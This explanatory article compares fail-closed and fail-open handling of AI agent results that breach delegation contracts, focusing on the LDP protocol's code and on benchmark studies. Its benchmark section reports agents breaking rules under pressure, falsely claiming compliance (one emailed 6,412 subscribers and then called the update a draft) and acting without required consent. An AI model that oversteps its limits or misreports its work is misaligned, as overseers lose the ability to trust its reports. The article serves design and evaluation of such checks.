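# Rejecting or Accepting AI Task Results That Break Their Contract: Fail-Closed and Fail-Open Policies

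## What is decided when an AI agent's result breaks its contract?

When a program delegates a task to an AI agent and the result breaks the agreed conditions, a fail-closed or fail-open policy determines whether the program accepts it. An AI agent here means a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often calling other software. Under a fail-closed policy, the delegating program rejects the result and receives an error. Under a fail-open policy, it accepts the result as complete and records the breach. The choice of policy matters most when agents pass work to one another and no person reads each exchange.

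*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) gives an example in which an agent orders a summary and allows 6,000 tokens for the job. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes, and model providers charge by the token. The summary arrives, but producing it took 8,200 tokens, about 37% over the limit. That total covers the whole job. A 300-word summary is perhaps 400 tokens, so most of the 8,200 were presumably used to read the source and work through it.

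The agent or program that hands out the task is the delegator, and the agent that performs it is the delegate. The delegator sends its conditions with the task as a contract. Prakash's sample contract, for a summary of a quarterly report, requires no more than 300 words, with revenue figures and without speculative projections. It caps the job at 6,000 tokens and five US cents, sets a deadline, and limits how far the work may be passed down a chain of further agents. The code or model that checks the result is the validator, and a violation is a condition it finds broken. The contract also includes a failure policy, a rule set in advance for what happens to a result with a violation.

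This contract format is part of the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a set of message formats for passing tasks between language-model agents. Prakash added contracts because the better-known agent protocols, Google's A2A and Anthropic's MCP, gave a delegator no way to state a budget, a deadline or success criteria. A delegate that does not understand contracts just performs the task, and the delegator's own software compares the result with the deadline and the budget when it arrives. An LDP contract therefore does not prevent a delegate from exceeding either limit. Prakash concedes that a delegate can misreport its token use, which would make the budget check unreliable.

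Suppose the reported number is accurate. Under fail-closed, the delegator receives a typed error, which has fields that a program can read. In ldp_protocol's *error.rs*, part of the protocol's published code, those fields are a code, a category, a message, a severity, a flag for whether to retry, and an optional "partial output", which here contains the entire summary. The delegator can read the summary and override the policy to use it, or send the task to a cheaper delegate. Under fail-open, the delegator receives the same summary with the status "completed", and the violation is recorded. LDP includes that record in the result's provenance data, which covers who produced the result, how it was checked and which conditions it broke.

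The delegator has the same text under either policy. The policy determines what the program does if nobody intervenes. Somebody has to take a deliberate step to use the summary under fail-closed, or to refuse it under fail-open.

### A violation found, a check that could not run, and a missing check

The failure policy in this example applies only after the validator finds a violation. Sometimes the validator cannot check a condition because a service timed out, a number is missing or a model's reply is unreadable. If an LDP delegate sends no token count, for instance, ldp_protocol's *adapter.rs* skips the token comparison and returns the result as completed, even if the contract specifies fail-closed. Other conditions have no check. LDP stores success criteria as free text that its validator does not test, so a 900-word summary, for example, would pass. A missed violation is a broken condition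 that the validator does not report. The table applies LDP's behaviour to the summary task.

| Situation | In the summary task | Under fail-closed | Under fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check finds a violation | 8,200 tokens reported against a limit of 6,000 | Error, with the summary attached | Accepted, violation recorded |
| The check cannot run | No token count reported | Accepted, no violation recorded | Accepted, no violation recorded |
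| No check exists | 900 words against a limit of 300 | Accepted, no violation recorded | Accepted, no violation recorded |

The choice of policy changes the outcome only in the top row. Fail-closed protects a delegator only against late and over-budget results, provided the delegate reports its usage, even if the delegator believes it is protected against bad results in general.

Other software treats a check that could not run as a separate case. gate_contract, a small library for software build pipelines, has three outcomes, Pass, Fail and Unevaluable, and a blocking gate halts the run on Fail or Unevaluable. Its documentation explains, "'Could not check' is not 'fine'." Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a commercial product that screens agents' tool calls, has a separate option for what to do when the guard itself cannot reach a decision.

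The most developed version is in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across clusters of machines. Administrators can write rules about requests to change the cluster, for example that no deployment may have more than five copies. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes one setting for requests that break a rule, with the values Deny, Warn and Audit. Deny rejects the request. Warn lets it through and warns the requester, while Audit lets it through and records the problem in the audit log. A second setting, with the values Fail and Ignore, covers rules that produce an error when the system tries to evaluate them. A third covers missing parameters, such as when a rule's limit is stored in a file that does not exist.

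Kubernetes calls that second setting "failurePolicy" and applies it when a check breaks down. LDP has a field called "failure_policy", but it applies when a check works and finds something wrong. An engineer who moves from one system to the other could easily carry over the wrong meaning. Kubernetes' own guide states at one point that failurePolicy decides how the system treats a rule that evaluates to false, while its API reference states that it does not.

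Confusing the two can disable a safeguard. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model and act on the reply. One of them, Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI, has an optional policy enforcer that uses a model to check a tool call against a security policy before the call runs. The model can permit the call, block it or refer it to the user. But the code also permits the call if the reply is empty or cannot be parsed, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would block it if the enforcer raised an error, but the enforcer turns every failure into an ordinary approval, so neither guard ever acts.

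Silent fail-open means that a bad or unchecked result passes by default, with no declared policy and no record. It is very different from fail-open as LDP defines it, where the validator runs, finds the violation and records it. Arguments against fail-open are often about the silent kind and apply only partly to the declared kind.

Missing checks are also common. Of the conditions that Weng and colleagues found in prompts, 67% were "prompt-only", meaning that the program states them to the model but never verifies them. Code cannot check some of these, such as a request to reason carefully, but it could check others in a line or two. For example, the market analyst agent in the TradingAgents system prompts its model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Because the code does not count the indicators, no failure policy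 can act when the model returns a ninth.

### Finished results and pending actions

Gemini CLI's enforcer and the Kubernetes rules also both evaluate an action before it happens, whereas the token check on the summary evaluates a result after the work is done.

An action check can prevent harm by stopping an action before it happens. In its toolkit for building agents, OpenAI gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order. When the model calls the tool, the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the step, and if the person rejects it, the order stands. A result check happens after the delegate has done the task, so it cannot recall an email the delegate sent along the way. It can still keep a bad text from being used in the next step, and a person or program can inspect the text after rejecting it.

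Many delegated tasks involve both returning a result and taking an action. Suppose a delegate is asked to summarise a report and email it to the finance team, and it returns a result after sending the email. Rejecting that result changes the delegator's records but does not recall the email from the forty people who received it. The useful control here is an action check on sending the email, since the failure policy on the result decides only how the delegator treats the delegate's account of what it did.

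Some checks can either prevent an action or report on it afterward, depending only on when they run. According to OpenAI, the toolkit's input checks run at the same time as the agent by default. This saves time, but the model may have used tokens or run tools before a check halts it. Running the check first avoids this but adds a delay.

### Where "closed" and "open" come from

The vocabulary comes from access control. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting stored information, crediting the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (page reprinted in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*), which means access is denied unless some condition grants it.

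They argue that mistakes are easier to notice when a mechanism grants permission explicitly than when it lists the cases to exclude. A mistake in granting permission tends to refuse somebody who should have had access, and people find out quickly. A mistake in the list of exclusions tends to let somebody in, and normal use may never reveal it.

This argument works well for doors and files but less well for delegated work, because it relies on a locked-out person complaining. A delegator that is itself a program may respond to a false rejection (rejecting a result that was fit for use) by sending the task to another delegate. Then no one complains, and the only sign of the mistake is a somewhat larger bill.

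Safety engineers use a related term, *fail safe*, with a different aim. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to specified data, property and life. The entry notes that the failure may still compromise security and refers readers to "fail secure" for comparison. A door that unlocks when the power goes out is safe for the people inside but makes the building less secure. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Whether failing closed is the cautious choice depends on which harm one wants to prevent.

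The idea of a contract comes from software design. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, illustrates it with a courier in Paris. The client supplies a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Meyer applies the same idea to calls between pieces of software. A precondition states what the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition states what the called routine must deliver. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

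Apart from a false-alarm case for certain system signals, Meyer allows two responses when a routine cannot fulfil its contract. It can try again with another strategy, or it can restore a consistent state and report failure to its caller. He does not allow it to accept the breach and carry on, and he illustrates why with a textbook square-root routine. Given a negative number, the routine printed a message and returned as though nothing had happened, which Meyer calls "fooling the caller". The message recorded the problem but never reached the program that needed it. The same objection applies to declared fail-open whenever the log and the result go to different places.

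Meyer's strictness, however, rests on an assumption that does not hold for language models. He assumes that a violation always reveals a bug, which a programmer should find and remove, and that once a library is trusted enough, its postconditions may no longer need checking. But a model's output varies from run to run. As Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition of a model call never holds by construction, only where the program checks it. Violations are therefore a normal part of operation, and some designers allow for them. In ExtensityAI's contract library, a failed contract sets a flag to false but never prevents the program's main method from running.

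### Why the words suit finished work badly

In access control, a system fails closed if the door stays shut when the lock or the login server breaks. In LDP, the validator is working properly and the task result has failed its check. Failing open is therefore less careless than it sounds, since the validator has run and recorded what it found. The term "fail closed" also overstates the security, because the delegator still receives the summary, attached to the error.

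Refusing a result also has a different effect from refusing access to a file, which leaves the file as it was and wastes little beyond somebody's time. A delegator that refuses a summary still doesn't have one, and the delegate has already done the work.

The summary that ran over its token limit may be excellent, and even better than one that kept within the limit, if the delegate spent the extra 2,200 tokens on reading the footnotes. Rejecting it does not recover any of the 8,200 tokens used, and a second attempt that used the full 6,000-token limit would bring the total to 14,200. Under Prakash's scheme of errors, a good summary that ran over budget can also be treated more harshly than a poor one that stayed within it, because a contract violation counts as fatal and is typically escalated, while a "quality" error counts as a warning and the work is typically accepted with a note.

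Rejecting the result may still be right. The agent may have used the extra 2,200 tokens reading the wrong document or running a loop that will last longer next time, and a delegator that accepts every overrun has no limit in practice. To decide, the delegator would have to know how the agent used those tokens and how good the summary is, and it can't learn either by comparing 8,200 with 6,000.

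## How do rejection with preserved output and acceptance with a log work?

In LDP, comparing 8,200 with 6,000 takes one line of code, and applying the failure policy takes a few more. The adapter, the part of the library that runs on the delegator's side, does both. It sends the task, collects the result and returns either a success or an error to the rest of the program.

LDP's *Changelog* (2026) lists contracts and typed errors as new in version 0.2.0, released on 15 March 2026. LDP's Python package was still at 0.2.0 in June 2026. The Rust code for that version is therefore the best guide to how the two policies behave, though a later release may have changed some details.

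### What a contract contains

A delegator can attach a contract to the message that submits a task, but LDP does not require one. Each contract has one failure policy that covers all its conditions. The table shows what the code does with each field of Prakash's sample.

| Field | Value in Prakash's sample | What version 0.2.0 does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ID | ctr-7f3a... | Copies it into the provenance record |
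| Objective | Summarise the quarterly report | Sends it, no check |
| Success criteria | At most 300 words; revenue figures | Sends them, no check |
| Safety constraints | No speculative projections | Sends them, no check |
| Delegation depth | 2 | Sends it, no check |
| Token budget | 6,000 | Compares it with the reported use |
| Cost budget | $0.05 | Compares it with the reported cost |
| Deadline | 15 March 2026, 18:00 UTC | Compares it with the delegator's clock |
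| Failure policy | Fail-closed | Applies it if a comparison fails |

The sample sets seven conditions, but the code checks only tokens, cost and deadline. To make the success criteria testable, Prakash proposes a formal language for rules such as a word count or a list of required fields. That would work for the 300-word limit, but "No speculative projections" is harder to check because a person or another model would have to read the summary and judge it.

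LDP's library also includes a minimal server for the delegate's side, meant for testing and research. The server passes the skill name and the input to the delegate's own code and ignores the contract. Success criteria such as the 300-word limit therefore reach the model behind the server, and affect its result, only if the delegator repeats them in the input.

Contracts are also missing from the protocol's written specification, a draft dated six days before version 0.2.0. *LDP Protocol Specification (RFC)* (Prakash, 2026) lists five requirements for conforming implementations, none of which concerns contracts. The draft's provenance record has fields for the model version, the delegate's confidence and the time of production, among others, but none for tokens or cost. Another team could build a delegate that conforms fully and still sends the delegator no usage figures to check.

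### How the adapter handles a result

Suppose the delegator submits the summary task and then asks for its status from time to time. LDP's adapter does the following:

1. It sends the task and keeps a copy of the contract in memory under the task's ID.
2. Each time the delegator asks for the status, it queries the delegate. Until the delegate finishes, it returns "submitted" or "working".
3. When the result arrives, it compares the time, the tokens and the cost with the contract. For each limit exceeded, it adds a short code to a list. The summary gets the code "budget_tokens_exceeded".
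4. It writes the contract's ID, the list of violations and a true-or-false field named "contract_satisfied" into the provenance record.
5. It attaches the record to the output. A structured output gains an extra field, while a plain text goes into a new object together with the record.
6. If the list has any entries and the policy is fail-closed, it returns Failed. In every other case it returns Completed.

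Both policies use the same checks and the same provenance record, and differ only in the last step. The fail-closed policy returns Failed with the error code CONTRACT_VIOLATED and includes the summary and its provenance record as partial output. The fail-open policy returns Completed with the summary and its record, which are the only fields LDP gives it.

The delegator can still lose the rejected summary, because the adapter does not save it anywhere and the only copy on the delegator's side is in the error. Programmers often log an error by printing it, and LDP's printed form includes the category, the code and the message but not the partial output. A program that only logs the error this way loses the summary. If the delegate uses the reference server, the delegator can get another copy by asking for the status again, because that server keeps finished tasks in memory until the client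 cancels them. Other delegates may not keep them.

A violation is also easy to overlook under fail-open because the compiler doesn't require code to check for it. Rust makes a programmer who branches on the task's status either handle the Failed case or deliberately ignore it. But a clean summary and an over-budget one both come back as Completed, so the developer has to remember to check the "contract_satisfied" field inside the output and handle the case where it is false.

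### Why a violation is fatal and not retryable

LDP's code sorts errors into eight categories and gives each a fixed severity and retry flag. Prakash describes seven of these categories, with a typical response to each. The eighth, security, covers cases such as a message resent to trick the receiver.

| Category | Severity | Retry? | Typical response, per Prakash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Fatal | No | Escalate |
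| Security | Fatal | No | None given |
| Identity | Error | No | Treat as an authentication failure |
| Capability | Error | No | Choose another delegate |
| Runtime | Error | Yes | Retry, or use another delegate |
| Session | Error | Yes | Set up the session again |
| Quality | Warning | No | Accept with a warning |
| Transport | Warning | Yes | Retry after increasing delays |

A contract violation is a policy error, so it is fatal and not retryable. Neither the paper nor the code gives a reason specific to contracts. The rule probably exists because policy errors also include more permanent refusals. For instance, the reference server returns a policy error when it refuses a session with a delegator from a domain it does not trust, and it would refuse again until somebody changed the settings.

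A missed deadline is similar, since a second attempt under the same contract would arrive later still. A token overrun is different, because the same model may use fewer tokens on another run, and the delegator could also try a cheaper delegate. The flag therefore makes most sense as an instruction not to repeat the same request automatically. The delegator can still try something else.

The fixed flags are unsuitable for some events. When a delegator cancels a task, LDP's server replies with a runtime error, and every runtime error is flagged as retryable. A recovery program that followed the flag would restart work the delegator had just stopped. The adapter happens to discard that reply, so this would affect only programs that read the server's messages directly.

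The adapter does not act on the severity or the retry flag, so the delegator's code has to decide what "fatal" means, and definitions vary. JamJet, a system for running agent workflows that can use LDP as a plug-in, defines a fatal failure as one that should abort the entire workflow. A developer who applied that definition to LDP's errors would stop the pipeline if one summary used too many tokens.

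All three limits also share the error code CONTRACT_VIOLATED, so only the message text and the provenance record show which limit a result exceeded. A delegator might well want to wait for a late summary but refuse to pay for an expensive one. To tell the two apart, its program would have to search the message for a phrase or extract the record from the partial output. Prakash introduced typed errors so that programs wouldn't have to interpret text, and they only partly achieve this.

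### What passes under fail-closed

A result with no token count or no cost figure passes even under fail-closed. The adapter also sets "contract_satisfied" to true, because that field depends only on whether the list of violations is empty. Anyone who later reads the record will see a satisfied contract, with no sign that the budget check never ran. The field can hold "no value" as well as true or false, so the code could have marked the contract as unverified without changing the format.

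Usage figures are normally missing with LDP's reference server. The server builds each provenance record from the delegate's ID and model version, and doesn't include token counts or cost. The developer's own code, which does the work, can return only an output to the server, so it can't add the figures to the record. Prakash's example of the 8,200-token summary therefore needs a delegate with different server code. Of the three limits, only the deadline can produce a violation with the published server.

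The adapter also skips the deadline check when it cannot read the deadline. It expects a standard date format that includes a time zone, as in "2026-03-15T18:00:00Z". If a developer leaves off the final "Z", which stands for UTC, the deadline is not enforced, even in a fail-closed contract, and the delegator gets no warning.

Even a valid deadline has no effect on a delegate that never finishes, because the check runs only when a result arrives. If the delegate is stuck in a loop at 18:05, the adapter still returns "working". A delegator that needs an answer by 18:00 has to run its own timer and cancel the task.

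Contracts can also disappear before the check. The adapter holds them in memory, so restarting the delegator's program erases them. If the program restarts after submitting the summary task and then requests the result, the adapter finds no contract under the task's ID and returns Completed without checking anything. The same happens if one copy of the program submits the task and another collects it. This matters most for long tasks, which are most likely to outlast the process that started them.

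Finally, the token budget covers one task at a time. The draft specification describes tracking the budget across all tasks in a session, but the contract check compares each result only with its own limit. With a limit of 6,000 tokens per task, ten summaries of 5,900 tokens each would pass, for a total of 59,000. If a delegator rejects a summary and resubmits the task with the same contract, the new attempt gets a fresh 6,000 tokens, so the delegator needs to keep its own running total to cap the number of tokens it uses across attempts.

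### Punctual results that count as late

The deadline check can also reject a result that was on time. Suppose the deadline is 18:00 and the delegate finishes the summary at 17:50, but the delegator does not ask for it until 18:05. The adapter compares the deadline with the delegator's clock at 18:05 and finds a violation. Under fail-closed it returns an error, and under either policy the record counts against the delegate.

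The adapter repeats the check at every status request. A program that collects the summary at 17:55 gets Completed. If it requests the status again at 18:05, perhaps because another part of the system needs the text, it gets Failed for the same summary. Developers can avoid this by storing and reusing the first response.

The provenance record's field for the time of production would give a fairer comparison, but the delegate fills it in and could enter an earlier time if the result was late. According to a comment in LDP's code, the delegator's clock is authoritative. This rule causes some false rejections, but the delegate cannot alter the time, so a late result can pass as punctual only if the delegator's own clock is slow. Frequent requests keep the error small. For example, when a delegator streams the task's progress, the adapter queries the delegate every second.

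### How the fail-open record disappears

Version 0.2.0 lacks the log that Prakash describes for fail-open. The adapter writes log messages when it starts and submits a task, but none when it finds a violation. The only trace of an accepted violation is the provenance record inside the output.

The record is inside the output by design. According to LDP's design notes, this lets it travel through JamJet without any change to JamJet. But the record lasts only as long as the output keeps its original form. If the next step in a pipeline passes only the summary's text to another agent, that agent doesn't receive the record.

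The adapter's "attach_provenance" setting controls whether it returns the provenance record with the output. With the setting off, the adapter still finds the violation and writes it into the record, but returns only the output. A developer might turn the setting off for an innocent reason, such as a later program that expects plain text.

Streaming also loses the violations, because the code attaches the provenance record to the output before checking the contract and never adds them later. Under fail-closed, this does limited damage because the error message still lists the violations. Under fail-open, the code returns the over-budget summary as Completed with no mention of the overrun.

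The streamed record may even be misleading. It comes from the delegate. The polling code overwrites the record's contract fields with the delegator's own findings, but the streaming code does not. A delegate could presumably send an over-budget summary with "contract_satisfied" already set to true, and the delegator would receive that value unchanged.

| How the delegator collects the result | Provenance setting | Violation under fail-closed | Violation under fail-open |
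|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the status | On | In the error message and the record | In the record |
| Asks for the status | Off | In the error message | No trace |
| Streams progress | On | In the error message | No trace |
| Streams progress | Off | In the error message | No trace |

Fail-open therefore leaves a record in only one of the four cases. In the other three, it works like silent fail-open, even though the developer declared a policy and the validator found the violation. Fail-closed preserves the record more reliably because the error itself includes the violations. A developer who wants fail-open with version 0.2.0 should collect results by asking for the status, leave the provenance setting on, and copy any violations into a separate log as soon as the result arrives.

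### What Prakash measured

Prakash measured how much time and data a contract adds to delegating a task. Checking the deadline and the budget takes 0.45 microseconds per result, and converting the data for transmission adds about 4 microseconds. A language model takes between half a second and five seconds to respond, so the check adds less than a millionth to the time of even the fastest call. A contract also lengthens the message that submits the task from 972 to 1,497 bytes. This is a 54% increase, but it is small compared with the documents that agents usually exchange.

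This overhead is low because the validator only compares a few numbers and dates that it already has. Judging whether a summary contains speculative projections would probably take another model call, which would add delay and expense. The measurement covers only the three limits in the code, so it doesn't show the overhead of checking everything a contract can state.

Prakash's experiments test how a delegator chooses among delegates, and the paper's 168 automated tests check the software. Neither compares the two failure policies or measures how many usable results fail-closed rejects, how many poor ones fail-open accepts, or how often a delegator uses the output attached to a rejection.

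### How other tools express the choice

Inkeep's *Output Contract* describes a similar choice in a framework for building agents. It is meant for pipelines in which one agent searches a knowledge base, another selects from the results and a third writes to the user. A developer can forbid the first two from writing free text, and can require each to return a particular kind of structured data or hand over to another agent. If an agent breaks the contract, the framework by default rejects the response and ends the run with an error that identifies the agent, the policy and the broken rule. The framework can instead issue a warning, in which case it logs the violation and passes the response on.

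Inkeep also prevents some violations. Its framework normally lets the model write prose at every stage, but a contract that forbids free text removes that option. If a contract requires a type of data that the agent does not have, the developer gets an error when registering the agent, before any task runs. LDP, by contrast, skips a deadline it cannot read. Inkeep's checks cover only the form of a response, so irrelevant search results in the right format would pass.

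AgentContract, a specification for contracts on agents' behaviour, allows a different response when each condition is violated. A sample file for its TypeScript version forbids the agent to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or to output anything that looks like a US Social Security number. It also limits a run to ten seconds and ten cents. The file blocks violations by default, but exceeding the time limit only triggers a warning, so a slow answer can still go through.

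An LDP contract applies a single policy to both the deadline and the budget, so a delegator willing to accept late work must also accept overspending. The delegator could leave the deadline out of the contract and check it separately, but it would have to keep its own record of late results.

In the Rust version of AgentContract, the developer's program passes the agent's output to the validator and gets back a list of violations, each with the action that applies. The program still has the output, whatever the list contains. The sample code only prints the blocking violations, so the developer has to write the code that withholds the output. This version lists validators for text patterns, time and cost, and presumably cannot judge a rule in plain language, such as the one about the system prompt. The TypeScript version offers a language model as an optional judge. The Rust version also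 has a component that writes an audit file separate from the output, which would keep a violation on record even if a later step discarded the output's other data.

JamJet's list of eleven failure types for delegated work has no setting for accepting or rejecting a result, so the program that receives a failure decides how to respond. Some of these failures include more detail than LDP's errors. A budget failure includes the limit, the actual amount and the unit, so a program can treat a 1% overrun differently from a threefold one. A failure for partly completed work includes the number of steps finished and the total. LDP uses the name "partial output" for both half a summary and a whole one, so a program cannot tell from the name which it has received.

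JamJet also sets the severity and the retry flag for each failure individually. In one of its tests, a task runs for 35 seconds against a limit of 30. The test marks the failure as an ordinary error, allows a retry, attaches the partial output and recommends a backup agent. LDP would mark a result that arrived five seconds late as fatal and not retryable.

| Tool | Choice after a violation | Default | What happens to rejected output |
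|---|---|---|---|
| LDP 0.2.0 | Fail-closed or fail-open, for the whole contract | Prakash names none | Attached to the error |
| Inkeep | Reject or warn, for each agent | Reject | The documentation does not mention keeping it |
| AgentContract | Block or warn, for each condition | Block, in the sample file | The calling program still has it, in the Rust version |
| JamJet | No such setting; the receiving program decides | None | Optional field in the failure |

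Contracts are optional in both Inkeep and LDP, and Inkeep rejects by default only if a developer has written one. Without a contract, an Inkeep agent's output is limited only by its prompt and model. LDP returns a task without a contract as Completed, however late or expensive it was.

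## How often are contracts broken, and do the checks notice?

A failure policy takes effect only when a delegate breaks a condition of the contract and the validator notices. Benchmarks give some idea of how often agents break conditions, because their designers can check the outcome without relying on the agent. Studies of published agent software show how good the checks in real programs are.

### How often agents break conditions

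*ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respect the limits on items that other software gives them. For example, a storage service may issue a download link that expires after 30 seconds and works only if the agent sends it back character for character. Wang and colleagues call such an item an "observation contract". The service sets these terms, not a delegator, but they resemble a deadline and a strict format rule in a delegated task.

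Suppose a service issues an item *o* at time *t* with a lifetime of *L* seconds, and the agent later submits *o′* at time *t′*. The agent keeps the contract if both of these hold:

- *t* ≤ *t′* < *t* + *L*
- hash(*o′*) = hash(*o*)

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice it changes if any character changes. The two conditions can fail separately. In one task, an agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. If the agent leaves the 10-second link until last, the link expires before the agent gets to it. In another task, part of the link is 256 characters long but the agent's tool accepts only 200, so an agent that pastes in the link sends a broken one, however fast it works.

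The benchmark has 33 tasks, 24 of which involve both conditions. It uses a simulated clock, and a program reads the log of the agent's requests, so agents get no credit for claiming to have followed the rules. Wang and colleagues ran each of 38 model variants three times on every task, for 99 attempts per variant. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% |
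| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1% |

Newer models sometimes did worse. GPT-5.1 failed 52% of its attempts, compared with 29% for GPT-5, and many of the added failures involved wrong or altered values. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages of training, since OpenAI built both models on the same base. A delegator that upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have needed its validator more than before.

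However, the failure rates include unfinished work as well as broken contracts. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, for example, scored zero because it stopped after one or two tries, before it reached any of the conditions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Inspect Evals' *ContractBench* page has instructions for running the benchmark on other models but lists no scores. Two studies from November 2026 tested newer models on different tasks, and their agents still broke conditions.

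*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (Dev, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 260 travel-planning requests. Because prices vary, each plan had to have at least a 90% chance of staying within the traveller's budget. Claude Opus 5.5 broke this requirement in 18% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 19% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Most of these plans had a chance of overspending just above the permitted 10%. The budgets were deliberately tight, and some were too small for any plan, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary trips. Each model had only one run.

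*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that had only one of its two required signatures. Nobody was available to grant an exception, and the software prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. On average, the models broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when the user had stated it in the task, and in 43.6% when it was in an internal document. The rate for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

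In 98.3% of the violations of document rules, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's session before the agent first used a work tool, so the agents had seldom overlooked the rule. A delegator should therefore put its conditions in the task itself. With LDP's reference server, the delegator has to do this anyway, because the contract never reaches the model. Lee and colleagues built every task around a conflict between the goal and the rule, so their figures apply to agents under pressure and are of little use for judging routine work.

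Overruns also happen in production. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents exceeded their budgets, sometimes because a cheap retry ran thousands of times. The catalogue includes only systems that had an overrun, so it cannot show how common overruns are.

### Violations that a check cannot see

A validator can miss a violation because it examines the wrong evidence, and the delegate's own report is especially weak evidence. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent had broken a rule. The agent falsely reported that it had complied in 60 of them and disclosed the violation in only 67. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft. Lee and colleagues detected the violations from tool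 logs and server state, and a validator that read only the reports would have missed many of them.

Checking the final state is safer, but it misses violations of rules about how the agent should get there. *Concordat* (2026) describes a customer-service test in which the agent had to get an explicit yes before it changed anything. When customers put pressure on an agent running Claude Haiku, it broke this rule in 13 tasks in the first run. The benchmark still gave full marks for eight of them because the database ended up as expected.

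A check can also miss violations because it relies on the same data as the delegate. The travel agents had a tool that estimated the risk of overspending from 2,000 simulated sets of prices. Dev and colleagues added a verifier that rechecked each plan and returned failures for revision, but it used the same 2,000 sets. When an agent adjusts a plan until it only just passes, it partly fits the plan to chance features of that sample, so the tool tends to underestimate the risk and the verifier repeats the error. With the verifier, Claude's rate of budget violations fell only from 18% to 15% and Gemini's from 30% to 28%, while GPT's stayed at 19%.

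Dev and colleagues then tested the plans on fresh price simulations and required a margin for statistical error. This removed the budget violations but also rejected 47 to 66 acceptable plans per agent. The share of feasible requests with a valid plan fell from 61–69% to 32–41%, though the agents had no chance to revise rejected plans.

### Expected and actual checks in 40 agent systems

Ordinary programs may lack the carefully designed checks that benchmarks have. Weng and colleagues looked for missing checks at 496 call sites, the places where the 40 agent systems in their study call a language model. Missing checks are hard to find because they leave no trace in the code. Somebody has to decide what the program ought to check, and may accept its omissions as normal if they read the code first.

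They dealt with this by dividing the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricting what each could see:

1. A specification agent reads the code and describes what the model call is supposed to achieve, without mentioning the existing checks.
2. A derivation agent sees only that description. It works out how the call could fail and lists the conditions needed to prevent this, which form the expected contract.
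3. An extraction agent sees only the code and lists the conditions that the program enforces, which form the implemented contract.
4. A comparison agent sees the description and both contracts, and judges whether the program satisfies each expected condition.

Suppose a program asks a model to choose one of five tools. The derivation agent would probably require that the chosen tool be among the five. If the code checks only that the reply contains the name of some tool, the comparison agent reports a gap. To avoid padding the list of conditions, the derivation agent could include a condition only if it could give a concrete failure that would happen without it. The condition also had to allow every legitimate reply and not be redundant with the others.

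The expected contracts contained 2,699 conditions, 63% of which the programs did not fully satisfy. Most often, a program checked the right property but only for some values or on some code paths. Conditions on the model's reply fared worst, with 72% not fully satisfied, even though 97% of the reply conditions that programs did implement were enforced in code. Developers evidently know that replies need checking, but their checks cover too little.

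In the study, 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% (26 of the 492 in this comparison) satisfied their whole expected contract. The median site satisfied a third of it.

The 63% is a better measure of how much is missing than the 5.3%, which exaggerates the problem because one gap is enough to fail a site. A typical model call had four expected conditions. If programs met each condition 37% of the time, independently of the others, they would meet all four only about 2% of the time.

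Both figures depend on which conditions the expected contracts include, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen different ones. Three of them reviewed the AI agents' work, making 17,428 judgments with a high rate of agreement, but they followed the same guidelines, so outsiders might not choose the same conditions. The specification agent also had to read the code, so the code's design could have influenced its descriptions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this reason, and leaving those out changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. The results cover open-source systems at a single point in their development, so commercial agents may have better or worse checks.

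A gap also differs from a violation because it means that a bad reply could get through, whether or not a model has ever produced one. The study measures the quality of the checks, while the benchmarks measure the violations that make the checks necessary.

### Checks on form and checks on meaning

About half of the gaps concern what a program accepts after the model replies. Weng and colleagues sorted these 829 gaps into five patterns.

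| What is wrong after the reply | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not check the content | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| It checks the format only in part | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| It replaces an invalid reply with a default (fail-open handling) | 146 | JARVIS treats any reply without a "yes" as a decision not to use a tool |
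| It does not check that an action is permitted | 138 | Goose accepts the names of tools it did not offer |
| It relies on the prompt alone | 43 | Gemini CLI trusts a flag in which the model reports that nothing changed |

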